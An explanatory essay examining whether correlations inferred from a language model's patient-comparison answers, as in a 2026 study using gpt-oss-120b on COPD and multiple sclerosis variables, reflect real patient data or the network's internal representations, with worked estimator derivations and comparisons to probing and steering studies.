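# Do correlations estimated from a language model's answers match its internal representations?

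## Three associations that may differ: in the answers, in the world and in the network

Large language models are trained to predict text, much of which describes the world, so they also acquire statistical regularities about things like patients, voters and prices. Some researchers now use the models to make statistical estimates. They ask a model many questions, fit a simple formula to the answers, and use the formula to calculate how strongly two quantities are correlated. That correlation could describe the world or something stored in the network, or it could mostly reflect the questions and the formula.

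FEV1 and DLCO are two tests for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term illness that limits airflow. FEV1 is the volume of air a patient can force out in one second. DLCO, the diffusing capacity for carbon monoxide, reflects how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. What is the correlation between FEV1 and DLCO "according to the model"?

*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72, calculated from the choices that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, made when comparing invented patients. This is a model-implied correlation, which is inferred from a model's answers under a stated assumption about how the model produces them.

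The correlation between FEV1 and DLCO is lower in real patients. *Clinical, Functional, and Comorbid Characteristics of COPD Patients with Impaired Diffusing Capacity* (Tang and Jiang, 2026) reports 0.394 among 650 patients at a hospital in Chongqing. *Investigating the relationships among lung function variables in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (Chuang and Lin, 2019) reports 0.34 among 88 men in Taiwan. Chuang and Lin also grouped lung tests by how the results vary together, and DLCO formed its own group, to which FEV1 contributed almost nothing. Both figures are empirical correlations, meaning they were measured in data about a population. They are far below 0.72, though the comparison is rough because the prompts behind that figure named no particular group of patients and Tang and Jiang correlated ranks instead of raw values.

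The third association is internal. It is a relation between the two variables in the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing text. Nobody appears to have published one for FEV1 and DLCO, although anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and look for it.

All three correlations have been measured for another pair of variables, moral and economic value. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences that each combine a good or bad action with a cheap or expensive object. In one, the narrator notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist while donating a kidney; in a variant, the watch is a $7,500 Omega. By design, the object's price was almost uncorrelated with the action's morality (r = 0.05). Yet when the model Qwen2.5 7B rated the sentences, its moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.73. Inside the network, the corresponding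 correlation changed sign, from 0.37 at an early stage of processing to −0.80 at a later one.

### Tools for looking from outside and from inside

The Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X\, s_Y}$$

If both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their average, *r* is also the slope of the best-fitting line. For a patient whose FEV1 is one standard deviation above average, a correlation of 0.72 predicts a DLCO 0.72 standard deviations above average, and a correlation of 0.34 predicts one 0.34 above. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance that the two quantities have in common, which is 52% for a correlation of 0.72 and 12% for 0.34.

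In a black-box query, the user sees a model's answer but not the calculation that produced it. For example, someone describes three patients in a chat window, asks whether the third is more like the first or the second, and gets back only "1" or "2".

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum of the inputs, fitted to another model's answers. Suppose a bank approves loans with a secret system. An outsider could submit a thousand invented applications and find that a score of 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt predicts nearly all the decisions. The weights describe how the decisions vary with income and debt, but they do not by themselves give the correlation between income and debt among borrowers. Inferring that correlation from the weights requires a further assumption about the decision rule, the computation that turns what a model represents into an answer.

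A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers, each of which performs one round of calculation and passes the result to the next. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network holds at a given layer and token position. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a question of ten tokens produces 320 hidden states.

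A probe is a small regression or classifier trained to read a quantity from hidden states. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, asked models questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" and fitted a regression to predict the true area from the hidden state at the end of the question. After training on 1,000 examples, the probe gives readings for new places. In the simplest case, the reading is $w \cdot h + c$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $c$ is a constant and $w$ is a list of weights that can be pictured as a direction in the space of hidden states. An accurate reading shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

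Steering tests whether the model uses a given direction in its hidden state. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The experimenter then observes how the output changes. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that pushing along a direction for a numeric property changes the model's output correspondingly. For instance, a push along the birth-year direction should change the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper from 1902, the correct year, to an earlier or later one.

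### Three definitions of an internal association

With these tools there are at least three ways to say that FEV1 and DLCO are associated inside a network.

*The angle between directions.* If direction $u$ encodes FEV1 and direction $v$ encodes DLCO, the cosine of the angle between them is a natural measure of their association. If the directions are perpendicular, the cosine is 0, and moving along one does not change the reading along the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a well-known example from word vectors, which represent single words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "doctor" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "nurse". In this example, the directions for gender and profession are not perpendicular.

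To measure the *correlation between probe readings*, one fits a probe for each variable, runs many prompts through the network and correlates the two columns of readings. In a closely related test, Takagi and colleagues measured how well a probe trained on one attribute predicts the true value of another. A probe trained on the years people started work predicted their birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did.

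*The effect of steering* is how far the model's estimate of DLCO moves when researchers move its representation of FEV1. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on the two axes of the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. In three small open models, steering along one axis also shifted the answers along the other, on average 72% to 81% as far.

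The three definitions of association can give different values for the same network, all of them correct. Suppose a toy network's hidden state has only two numbers, one for FEV1 and one for DLCO, each in standard deviations. Each number has its own slot, so the two directions are perpendicular and their cosine is 0. Across descriptions of COPD patients, the two numbers may well be correlated, say at 0.4. If a later layer adds half of the FEV1 number to the DLCO number before the network answers, raising the FEV1 number by 1 raises the DLCO estimate by 0.5.

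For the angle and the probe correlation, the algebra makes the difference plain. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states over the chosen prompts. Then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

The two are certain to agree if the hidden states vary equally in every direction and without correlation between directions. Otherwise the choice of prompts matters. If every prompt states both FEV1 and DLCO, and the researcher drew the values independently, the readings from a network that records them accurately will have a correlation near 0, however strong an association the network has learned. If the prompts state only FEV1 and the network fills in DLCO by a fixed linear rule, the readings will correlate at nearly 1 (or −1) even when the association is weak, and only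 the slope would reflect its strength.

The angle has a different weakness because it can reflect a shortage of dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so some must overlap even if nothing in the world connects them.

Steering results depend on how the experimenter built the direction. Dang and colleagues, like many others, averaged the activations for one set of texts and subtracted the average for an opposite set. If an FEV1 direction is built this way from texts in which healthy FEV1 values tend to come with healthy DLCO values, it will contain some DLCO from the start. A steering effect can also be stronger in one direction than the other, whereas a correlation is symmetric. Cho and colleagues found that interfering with a model's representation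 of morality changed its ratings of grammar and price more than interfering with grammar and price changed its ratings of morality. Comparing a steering effect with a correlation is also risky. Dang and colleagues note that their two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries and take the coupling in the models to mirror this. But their ratio ignores sign and depends on the scale of each axis, so the comparison supports little more than the claim that both couplings exist.

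Experiments confirm that the definitions can give different results in real networks. In two small models, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement*) isolated features that each tracked a single concept, such as tense or sentiment, and looked well separated by correlational measures. But steering one feature often shifted several other concepts too. The results can also match. For emotions in stories, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026, *Stories in Space*) could predict the effects of steering from the geometry of the concepts. Anyone who claims that a model "internally associates" two variables should therefore specify the definition, layer and prompts.

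### Non-linear answers and non-linear internals

A linear surrogate can go wrong at two levels that are easy to run together.

The answers may not follow a weighted sum. For example, a model's answers might depend on DLCO only when FEV1 is very low. A surrogate that gives DLCO the same weight everywhere would average over this and show a moderate influence that is accurate for hardly any patient. Researchers can detect this failure from the answers alone if they ask enough questions across the relevant ranges and check where the surrogate's predictions are wrong.

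The answers may also follow a weighted sum perfectly when the internal representations do not. Two networks could give identical answers to every question even though one stores FEV1 and DLCO as they are and the other stores their cubes, taking cube roots just before answering. If the two variables are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.72, their cubes correlate at only about 0.58. The same surrogate would fit both networks equally well, and asking more questions could not distinguish them.

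Kabus and colleagues report that their surrogate fits the model's choices well. This fit is evidence about how the model's answers vary over the range of values they tried, but it doesn't establish how the internal representations are structured. They list non-linear internal structure among the things their estimates may not capture.

### Why it matters which one an estimate measures

Many of the most widely used models are closed, so outsiders can question them but cannot read their hidden states, and often have only estimates built from answers. Schiekiera and colleagues give this as a practical reason for comparing answers with hidden states in open models. Their method, representational similarity analysis, compares two tables of pairwise similarities.

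How much a mismatch matters depends on what the answers are used for. Kabus and colleagues present their correlations as a building block for medical decisions, where agreement with patient data matters most. A correlation of 0.72 would mislead a doctor if the correlation among patients is 0.34, even if 0.72 matched the network's internal representations. Survey researchers who give models questionnaires such as the World Values Survey need to know whether the answers reflect a stable disposition at all. Direct questions often draw refusals or bland middle positions, so Dang and colleagues replaced them with forced choices between two courses of action.

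The internals may matter most to someone auditing a model for bias. Cho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between the economic ratings of GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model, and human ratings of morality, but could not look for its source in the activations. The closed models' grammar ratings hardly depended on whether a sentence described something wicked, so these models seemed not to confuse grammar with morality. But embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families, which turn text into lists of numbers instead of answering questions, did show this confusion. Cho and colleagues suspect that the closed models contain it too and that later processing overrides it. The evidence is indirect because an embedding model is a separate network, but if they are right, an audit based only on the grammar ratings would have missed the association.

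## Estimating correlations from a model's comparisons of patients

Kabus and colleagues at the University of Freiburg estimated the correlation of 0.72 between FEV1 and DLCO from hundreds of single-digit answers, without the model ever stating a correlation. They used this indirect method because they distrust the number a model gives when asked for it directly. A model might repeat a figure from one paper in its training data when the question calls for a summary of many. Even if the figure is plausible, nobody can tell whether the model relies on the same relationship when it later helps with a decision. They argue that researchers should treat a model as a subject to measure and put little trust in its reports about itself.

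*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of simulated consumer demand, provides some support for this outside medicine. It compared the choices a model made with the probabilities the model gave when asked how likely it was to make them. It reports that the two differed and produced markedly different demand curves.

Psychologists have long got around unreliable self-reports by asking people to compare things. A triplet question asks whether a third item is more similar to the first or to the second. Given enough answers, an algorithm can place all the items on a map so that the distances agree with as many answers as possible. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) evaluates algorithms of this kind. The Freiburg group had already used triplets in *Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (2026), where a dermatologist compared wound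 photographs in 513 triplets. The group used the answers to judge how well computer representations captured the wounds. In the newer study, a language model answers the questions and the researchers invent the patients. They don't need a map because they already know every value in the question, and they can change one value at a time to see when the answer flips.

### Three invented patients

An example question uses FEV1 and DLCO, both expressed in standard deviations from the population average. Patient 1 has an FEV1 of −0.5 and Patient 2 has an FEV1 of +0.5. The question gives no DLCO for either. Patient 3 has an FEV1 of −0.2 and a DLCO of +1.0. Is Patient 3 more similar to Patient 1 or to Patient 2?

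On FEV1 alone, the answer is Patient 1, who is 0.3 away from Patient 3, compared with 0.7 for Patient 2. If the model treats the two tests as unrelated, Patient 3's DLCO doesn't help because there is nothing to compare it with. But if the model associates a high FEV1 with a high DLCO, then Patient 2 probably has a higher DLCO than Patient 1, which makes Patient 2 look more like Patient 3. If the association is strong enough, the answer changes to Patient 2.

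The less DLCO has to rise to outweigh the difference in FEV1 and change the model's answer, the stronger the association its answers imply. If even an extreme DLCO doesn't change the answer, the implied association is weak.

### The wording of the prompt

The prompt for lung disease first assigns the model the role of a pneumologist who specializes in obstructive and restrictive lung disease. (For multiple sclerosis, the other disease in the study, the role is a neurologist.) It then explains the scale and lists the three patients, with "missing" where Patients 1 and 2 have no value. The next instruction is to infer the missing values from those present. The line after that reads, "Be mindful that clinical variables and biomarkers tend to be highly correlated." Finally, the model must choose a patient and reply with only "1" or "2".

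The method depends on the instruction to infer the missing values, because without it a model could compare the three FEV1 values and ignore the DLCO. But since the model is told to apply a relationship, its answers don't show whether it would do so when answering an ordinary medical question.

The reminder about high correlations is more worrying because it concerns the very quantity being estimated. Suppose that without the reminder, one standard deviation of DLCO influenced the choice half as much as one standard deviation of FEV1, and that the same held with the two tests swapped. The method would then give a correlation of 0.5. If the reminder led the model to give the extra value more influence, raising both ratios to 0.7, the estimate would rise to 0.7 even though nothing the model had learned about lungs had changed.

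Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Research on anchoring offers a loose parallel. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that several groups have found that a number mentioned in a prompt can pull a model's estimates toward it, and that one found that models with low confidence are susceptible even when they are accurate. The reminder contains no number, but if it works similarly, it would inflate the estimates most for pairs of variables that the model knows little about.

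The multiple sclerosis questions contained the same reminder, and most of the resulting correlations were below 0.25, so the reminder does not push every estimate to a high value. It could still raise all of them somewhat. Repeating the questions without it would be an easy check, but Kabus and colleagues don't report doing this.

### From choices to a correlation

For each pair of variables, Patient 3's two values range from −1.4 to +1.4 in steps of 0.2. That makes 15 values for each variable and 225 combinations. The researchers collected three answers per combination, and up to six if the first three disagreed. (They report 52,545 requests to the larger model for all 64 pairs of variables. The grid as described would need at least 86,400 answers, perhaps because some requests returned more than one.)

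They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options. With FEV1 written as $F$ and DLCO as $D$, the probability that the model picks Patient 2 is

$$P(\text{Patient 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 D)}}$$

The sum in the exponent is the linear surrogate. Its slopes, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, give the influence of Patient 3's FEV1 and DLCO on the choice, and $\beta_2/\beta_1$ is the slope ratio. If the ratio is 0.8, one standard deviation of DLCO has the same effect as 0.8 standard deviations of FEV1. Assuming $\beta_0$ is zero, the result for the patient above is −0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.6, which is positive, so the surrogate predicts Patient 2. With a ratio of 0.1, the result is −0.1 and the surrogate predicts Patient 1.

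A slope ratio is not yet a correlation. To convert one into the other, Kabus and colleagues have to assume a decision rule. They suppose that the model treats Patient 3's stated FEV1 as an imperfect measurement of the patient's true FEV1. The DLCO then provides a second estimate of the same thing, because the two tests are related by a straight line with slope $\rho\, s_F/s_D$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $s_F$ and $s_D$ are the standard deviations. The model combines the two estimates, giving weight $w_1$ to the stated FEV1 and weight $w_2$ to the FEV1 predicted from DLCO, with more weight on whichever has less error. It then picks the patient on the same side of the midpoint as the combined estimate. Under this rule,

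$$\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}\cdot\frac{s_F}{s_D}\cdot\rho$$

So the slope ratio contains the correlation, but mixed with the spreads of the two variables and with the weights. To separate them, the researchers ask everything again with the variables swapped. Now all three patients have a DLCO and only Patient 3 has an FEV1. The swapped ratio contains $s_D/s_F$, so the spreads cancel when one multiplies the two ratios together. The weights need not cancel. The estimator treats them as if they did, at least roughly:

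$$\left(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\right)_{\text{original}} \times \left(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\right)_{\text{swapped}} \approx \rho^2$$

The estimated correlation is the square root of this product, with the sign taken from the slopes. For example, ratios of 0.80 and 0.65 have a product of 0.52 and give a correlation of 0.72. The conversion depends on an assumed decision rule, in which the model adjusts the FEV1 of Patient 3. This differs slightly from the prompt's instruction to fill in DLCO for Patients 1 and 2.

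The fit also provides a standard error for each slope, which the researchers use to calculate a confidence interval for the correlation. This calculation treats repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence, which may overstate how much evidence there is. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models the same questions ten times, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b. Each question was whether an answer to a reasoning problem matched the correct one. On the main set of problems, repeated judgments of the same item were so similar that ten carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments. A standard statistical model that ignored this similarity gave 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate that missed the true value in all 42 settings.

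At the same level of repetition, the three answers per combination in the patient study would carry as much information as 1.05 to 1.5 independent answers. The real loss is probably smaller, because answers to the same question resemble each other largely because the question is easy, and the logistic regression already accounts for that. Still, the published intervals are probably too narrow, by an unknown amount.

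### Correlations in lung disease and multiple sclerosis

The surrogate described the choices well. As Patient 3's values rose, the share of answers for Patient 2 changed smoothly and in one direction, and the fitted boundary between the two choices followed the data for every pair. Some of the correlations for gpt-oss-120b are below.

| Disease | Variables | Model-implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
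| COPD | DLCO and total lung capacity | 0.75 |
| COPD | FEV1/FVC (share of a full forced breath exhaled in the first second) and FEF25-75 (flow in the middle of that breath) | 0.73 |
| COPD | FEV1 and DLCO | 0.72 |
| COPD | FEV1 and FEF25-75 | 0.68 |
| COPD | FEV1 and R5-R20 (a measure of airway resistance) | −0.16 |
| COPD | FEV1/FVC and total lung capacity | −0.55 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Time to walk 25 feet and volume of brain lesions on T2 scans | 0.40 |
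| Multiple sclerosis | Two blood markers of nervous system damage, sNfL and sGFAP | 0.38 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Overall disability and mental processing speed | −0.08 |

In COPD, the variables from spirometry, in which a patient blows into a tube as hard as possible, correlate strongly with one another (0.68 to 0.73). Measures from oscillometry, which tests the airways during normal breathing, correlate only weakly with the rest. In multiple sclerosis, no correlation exceeds 0.40. Kabus and colleagues suggest that the literature on how different kinds of multiple sclerosis measurements relate may be sparser or more mixed, so the model represents those relationships less strongly.

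They call the results clinically plausible, mostly because of the signs and the general pattern. COPD can trap air in the lungs and enlarge them, so it makes sense that a lower FEV1/FVC goes with a larger lung capacity. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a correlation of 0.3 has the same sign as one of 0.7. In the patient data, the correlation between FEV1 and DLCO is much closer to 0.3.

The correlations also fail to fit together. If a variable correlates at $a$ with one variable and at $b$ with another, those two cannot have just any correlation with each other. The lowest possible value is

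$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

In the estimates, DLCO correlates at 0.75 with total lung capacity and at 0.67 with FEV1/FVC. In any single population, the correlation between total lung capacity and FEV1/FVC would then have to be at least about 0.01, but the estimate is −0.55. That estimate is also too low given the estimates for FEV1, which correlates at 0.69 with FEV1/FVC and at 0.55 with total lung capacity. Those two values would require a correlation of at least about −0.23.

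The method allows this because it estimates the correlation for each pair separately. The model may draw on different kinds of patients for different questions. The main prompts name no patient group, and the role they assign covers both obstructive disease, in which the lungs can become too large, and restrictive disease, in which they are too small. The model could be using restrictive disease to relate lung capacity to DLCO and obstructive disease to relate lung capacity to FEV1/FVC. The inconsistency could also come from the estimator. In either case, the table of correlations cannot describe a single population of patients represented in the model.

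The researchers repeated the main experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, and found similar correlations that were slightly closer to zero. They take this as a sign that the smaller model has internalized the correlations less strongly. But it might have learned the same associations and made less use of Patient 3's extra value when choosing, which would also lower the slope ratio. Randomness in its answers is a less likely cause, because it would flatten both slopes and leave their ratio about the same.

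In the other check, they moved the reference value, which is the midpoint between Patients 1 and 2. The estimates were stable as long as it stayed within about one standard deviation of the average, and tended to shrink toward zero beyond that. The correlation between FEV1 and DLCO was an exception, staying high at a reference value of about +1. The researchers expected some shrinkage, reasoning that differences between patients are harder to detect at the extremes. That may well be right, but shrinkage departs from their formula, in which the slopes are the same wherever the midpoint lies. The estimates are therefore best read as describing comparisons between fairly typical patients.

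### Asking for the correlation directly

Kabus and colleagues also asked the model directly for the Pearson correlation between two variables. They told it to consider the physiology and any studies it knew of, and to give a number on the last line. They repeated each question 50 times, and the answers varied a lot, with standard deviations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. For total lung capacity and PM2.5, a measure of fine particles in the air, the answers formed two clusters, one positive and the other negative. The triplet method gave much narrower confidence intervals, and the researchers conclude that it is less noisy.

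The comparison is not quite fair, because the spread of the direct answers measures how far a single answer tends to fall from the average, while the confidence interval measures the uncertainty in a figure calculated from hundreds of answers. The direct method's equivalent is the uncertainty in the average of its 50 answers, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of 50. For standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3, that is 0.014 to 0.042. So averaging 50 direct answers also gives a precise estimate.

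An average would be misleading for the two-clustered case, since it would fall between the clusters at a value the model rarely gives. The clusters show that the model's answers disagree even on the sign of the relationship. The triplet method would not show this, because it reduces the answers to one correlation and an interval. Oddly shaped distributions also seem to be common for direct answers. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) describes a method that asks a model for a correlation and builds a full distribution from the scores the model assigns to the possible answers. Of 2,096 such distributions, all but one failed a test for a bell curve.

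More fundamentally, a narrow interval is evidence that an estimate is precise, not that it is accurate. The interval around 0.72 reflects how much the estimate would vary if the researchers ran the same questions through the same model and formula again. It doesn't account for errors that recur each time, such as the reminder in the prompt inflating the estimate or the formula assuming a decision rule that the model does not follow.

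Research on simulated survey respondents shows how large such errors can be. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had models answer two questionnaires on behalf of 85 real people, one about belief in a just world and the other about gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. The people's own scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. Across 252 reasonable combinations of model, settings and prompt, the correlation in the models' answers ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

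Some of the variation is due to chance, because 85 people is a small sample, but chance cannot explain a range this wide. The range was just as wide among combinations that set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting, asking again should give much the same answers, so a researcher who tried only one combination could easily mistake a repeatable result for a correct one. The average over all combinations was 0.21, close to the human figure. Kabus and colleagues used one wording for their triplet questions and two models from the same family, so we cannot tell from their study how much their correlations would change under other reasonable choices.

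Direct questions have worked better with human experts. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting people to estimate how strongly variables are related. Asking for the correlation was the most accurate, and the answers varied less than correlations derived by the other methods. Direct answers were also not prone to the mathematical inconsistency that affected some of the alternatives. Language models may be different, and the experts did not answer triplet questions about patients. But Clemen and colleagues measured accuracy, while the patient study compares the methods only by the spread of their estimates and how much those estimates respond to changes in the described population.

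It is also unclear which feature of the triplet method explains the difference in results. Only the triplet prompt includes the reminder that clinical variables tend to be highly correlated. The direct prompt invites the model to discuss conflicting studies, which could make its answers more varied. A cleaner comparison would give both prompts the same background information and change only the question.

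### From correlations to possible causes

Kabus and colleagues also use their correlations to look for causes, with a technique called invariant causal prediction. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) for real data gathered under different conditions. A formula that predicts, say, DLCO from all its direct causes should be the same in every group of patients, provided that nothing interferes with DLCO itself. With other predictors, the formula will often change from group to group. The technique tests every combination of candidate causes, rejects those whose formula changes significantly, and keeps only the variables that appear in all the remaining combinations. In place of real groups, the Freiburg researchers used three descriptions per disease, such as long-term smokers at a COPD clinic or city dwellers who don't smoke but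 breathe polluted air. Five links survived: from smoking history to DLCO, from PM2.5 to total lung capacity, from body mass index to R5-R20, from the volume of T1 "black holes" (a type of brain lesion) to disability, and from the blood marker sGFAP to a test of manual dexterity. Three of these depended on results close to the cutoff of p = 0.05. The body mass index link passed with p = 0.056, the PM2.5 link relied on values of 0.052 and 0.061, and the disability link survived only because a rival explanation was rejected at 0.048. The original technique also tests a model with no causes, which would rule out every link if it passed, but the published table covers only combinations with at least one candidate. The technique did not identify smoking as a cause of a low FEV1/FVC, although it is a well-known one. The researchers attribute this to the technique being conservative, and present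 the links as candidates that agree with the model's pattern of answers.

### Stated limitations and the open weights

The method's main limitation, which Kabus and colleagues acknowledge, is that it "recovers model-implied rather than empirical clinical associations". They add that the step from slopes to correlations depends on the estimator's assumptions, and that it "may not capture non-linear internal structure". They also note that they studied only two diseases, a modest number of variables and a small set of models. They offer the method as an exploratory tool for studying the associations in language models.

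Their wording sometimes goes further than this. They describe the associations as "represented in LLMs", and they explain the smaller model's weaker correlations in terms of what it has internalized. Both claims are about the network's internals, but the only evidence for them is the models' answers.

The Freiburg group could have recorded the hidden states of gpt-oss-120b while it answered the triplet questions, because they ran the model in their own cluster. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the group used a processor of that class. The model has 36 layers, with 2,880 numbers in each hidden state. Both gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might have shown whether the model inferred the missing values as instructed.

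Kabus and colleagues give reasons for not examining the model's internals. Methods that do so often assume that the relevant computation happens in an identifiable place, and information found in the hidden states may play no part in the answer. They are also wary of written reasoning, which can be a justification made up after the model has reached its answer. These are good reasons not to treat a probe or a written explanation as conclusive evidence of what a model associates. But they also apply to the triplet method, which assumes a particular computation without checking that the model performs it.

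## What correlation the fitted slopes stand for

If a language model represents a correlation of 0.7 between FEV1 and DLCO and uses it sensibly to answer triplet questions, the estimate from the method of Kabus and colleagues still depends on the model's decision rule. Three rules that a careful doctor could defend lead to estimates of 0.7, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.35, and exactly 0. The calculations below start from the published equations and table of lung correlations. We show every step because Kabus and colleagues did not publish these calculations.

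### Three decision rules for a stored correlation of 0.7

FEV1 and DLCO are both measured in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1. $\rho$ is the model's correlation between them. Patients 1 and 2 have FEV1 values of −0.5 and +0.5 and no DLCO value. Patient 3 has an FEV1 of $f$ and a DLCO of $d$.

Under rule A, the model fills in the missing values and compares ordinary distances. The best guess for a missing DLCO is $\rho$ times the patient's FEV1, which gives −0.5ρ for Patient 1 and +0.5ρ for Patient 2. The squared distances from Patient 3 are then

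$$D_1^2 = (f+0.5)^2 + (d+0.5\rho)^2, \qquad D_2^2 = (f-0.5)^2 + (d-0.5\rho)^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $2f + 2\rho d$, so Patient 2 is closer whenever $f + \rho d$ is positive. DLCO therefore counts $\rho$ times as much as FEV1, and the slope ratio is 0.7. Swapping the variables gives the same ratio, so the estimate is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.7} = 0.7$, the correct value.

Rule B is the measurement-error rule from which Kabus and colleagues derive their estimator. The model averages Patient 3's stated FEV1, which has error variance $\sigma^2$, with the FEV1 predicted from DLCO, using the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. For standardized variables, the slope ratio is $\rho\, w_2/w_1$, and putting in the published formulas for the weights gives

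$$\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1} = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1 - \rho^2}$$

For $\rho = 0.7$, $1-\rho^2$ is 0.51. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.7 × 0.5/1.01, or about 0.35. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, which means the typical measurement error is half as large as the typical difference between patients, the ratio is 0.7 × 0.25/0.76, or about 0.23. When the two tests are equally noisy, swapping them gives the same ratio, so these are also the final estimates.

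The fraction multiplying $\rho$ is below 1 in both directions (unless the correlation is perfect), so multiplying the ratios compounds the two shrinkages. Swapping the variables was meant to cancel the effect of the weights, at least roughly, but it doesn't. The method therefore understates every correlation under the rule that justifies it. With no measurement error, it would return 0, because a model that puts full weight on the stated FEV1 would put none on DLCO.

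The published version of rule B may also contain a mistake. It adds $\sigma^2$ to the error of the FEV1 predicted from DLCO, although noise in the FEV1 test should not affect a prediction that doesn't use that test. Without the extra term, the ratio is $\rho\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. The estimates become 0.34 for $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, 0.69 for 0.5 and 1.37 for 1, and the last is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The corrected rule can overstate or understate the correlation, and it gives the right answer only when $\sigma^2$ equals $1-\rho^2$.

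Rule C fills in the missing values like rule A but uses the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far apart two cases are when the variables overlap. For two patients who differ by $\Delta f$ in FEV1 and by $\Delta d$ in DLCO, its square is

$$(\Delta f)^2 + \frac{(\Delta d - \rho\,\Delta f)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second term compares the part of DLCO that FEV1 doesn't predict. This part is zero for patients 1 and 2, because the model predicted their DLCO from their FEV1. The second term is therefore $(d-\rho f)^2/(1-\rho^2)$ for both of them and cancels when the model compares the distances. Only FEV1 affects the choice, so the estimate is 0 whatever correlation the model represents internally.

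There is some logic to this, although it sounds perverse. Patient 3's high DLCO and lowish FEV1 are an unusual combination, and equally unusual compared with either of the other patients. For the example patient with an FEV1 of −0.2 and a DLCO of +1.0, rule A selects Patient 2 by a wide margin, rule B with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ selects Patient 2 very narrowly, and rule C selects Patient 1.

The prompt tells the model to infer the missing values for Patients 1 and 2 and then choose the more similar patient. The most natural reading is rule A, though the wording also allows rule C. Rule B doesn't involve filling in any values for Patients 1 and 2. So if the model follows the most natural reading, the estimator works, but for a different reason than the one given in its derivation.

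### The same answers from different stored correlations

The calculation also runs backward. Given an estimate of 0.72, as for FEV1 and DLCO, each rule implies a different correlation inside the model:

| Decision rule | Estimate if the model holds 0.70 | What the model holds if the estimate is 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| A: fill in, ordinary distance | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| B as published, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.93 |
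| B as published, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| C: fill in, Mahalanobis distance | 0 | No value fits |

The answers rule out a model that followed only rule C, which would never produce an estimate of 0.72. They don't distinguish rule A from rule B, because both rules divide the answers along a straight line and a logistic regression can fit either. Under rule B, the model's correlation would be even further from the 0.34 to 0.39 found in patients. A model that held no correlation, but gave DLCO a weight of 0.72 because it was prompted to expect high correlations, would also give the same answers.

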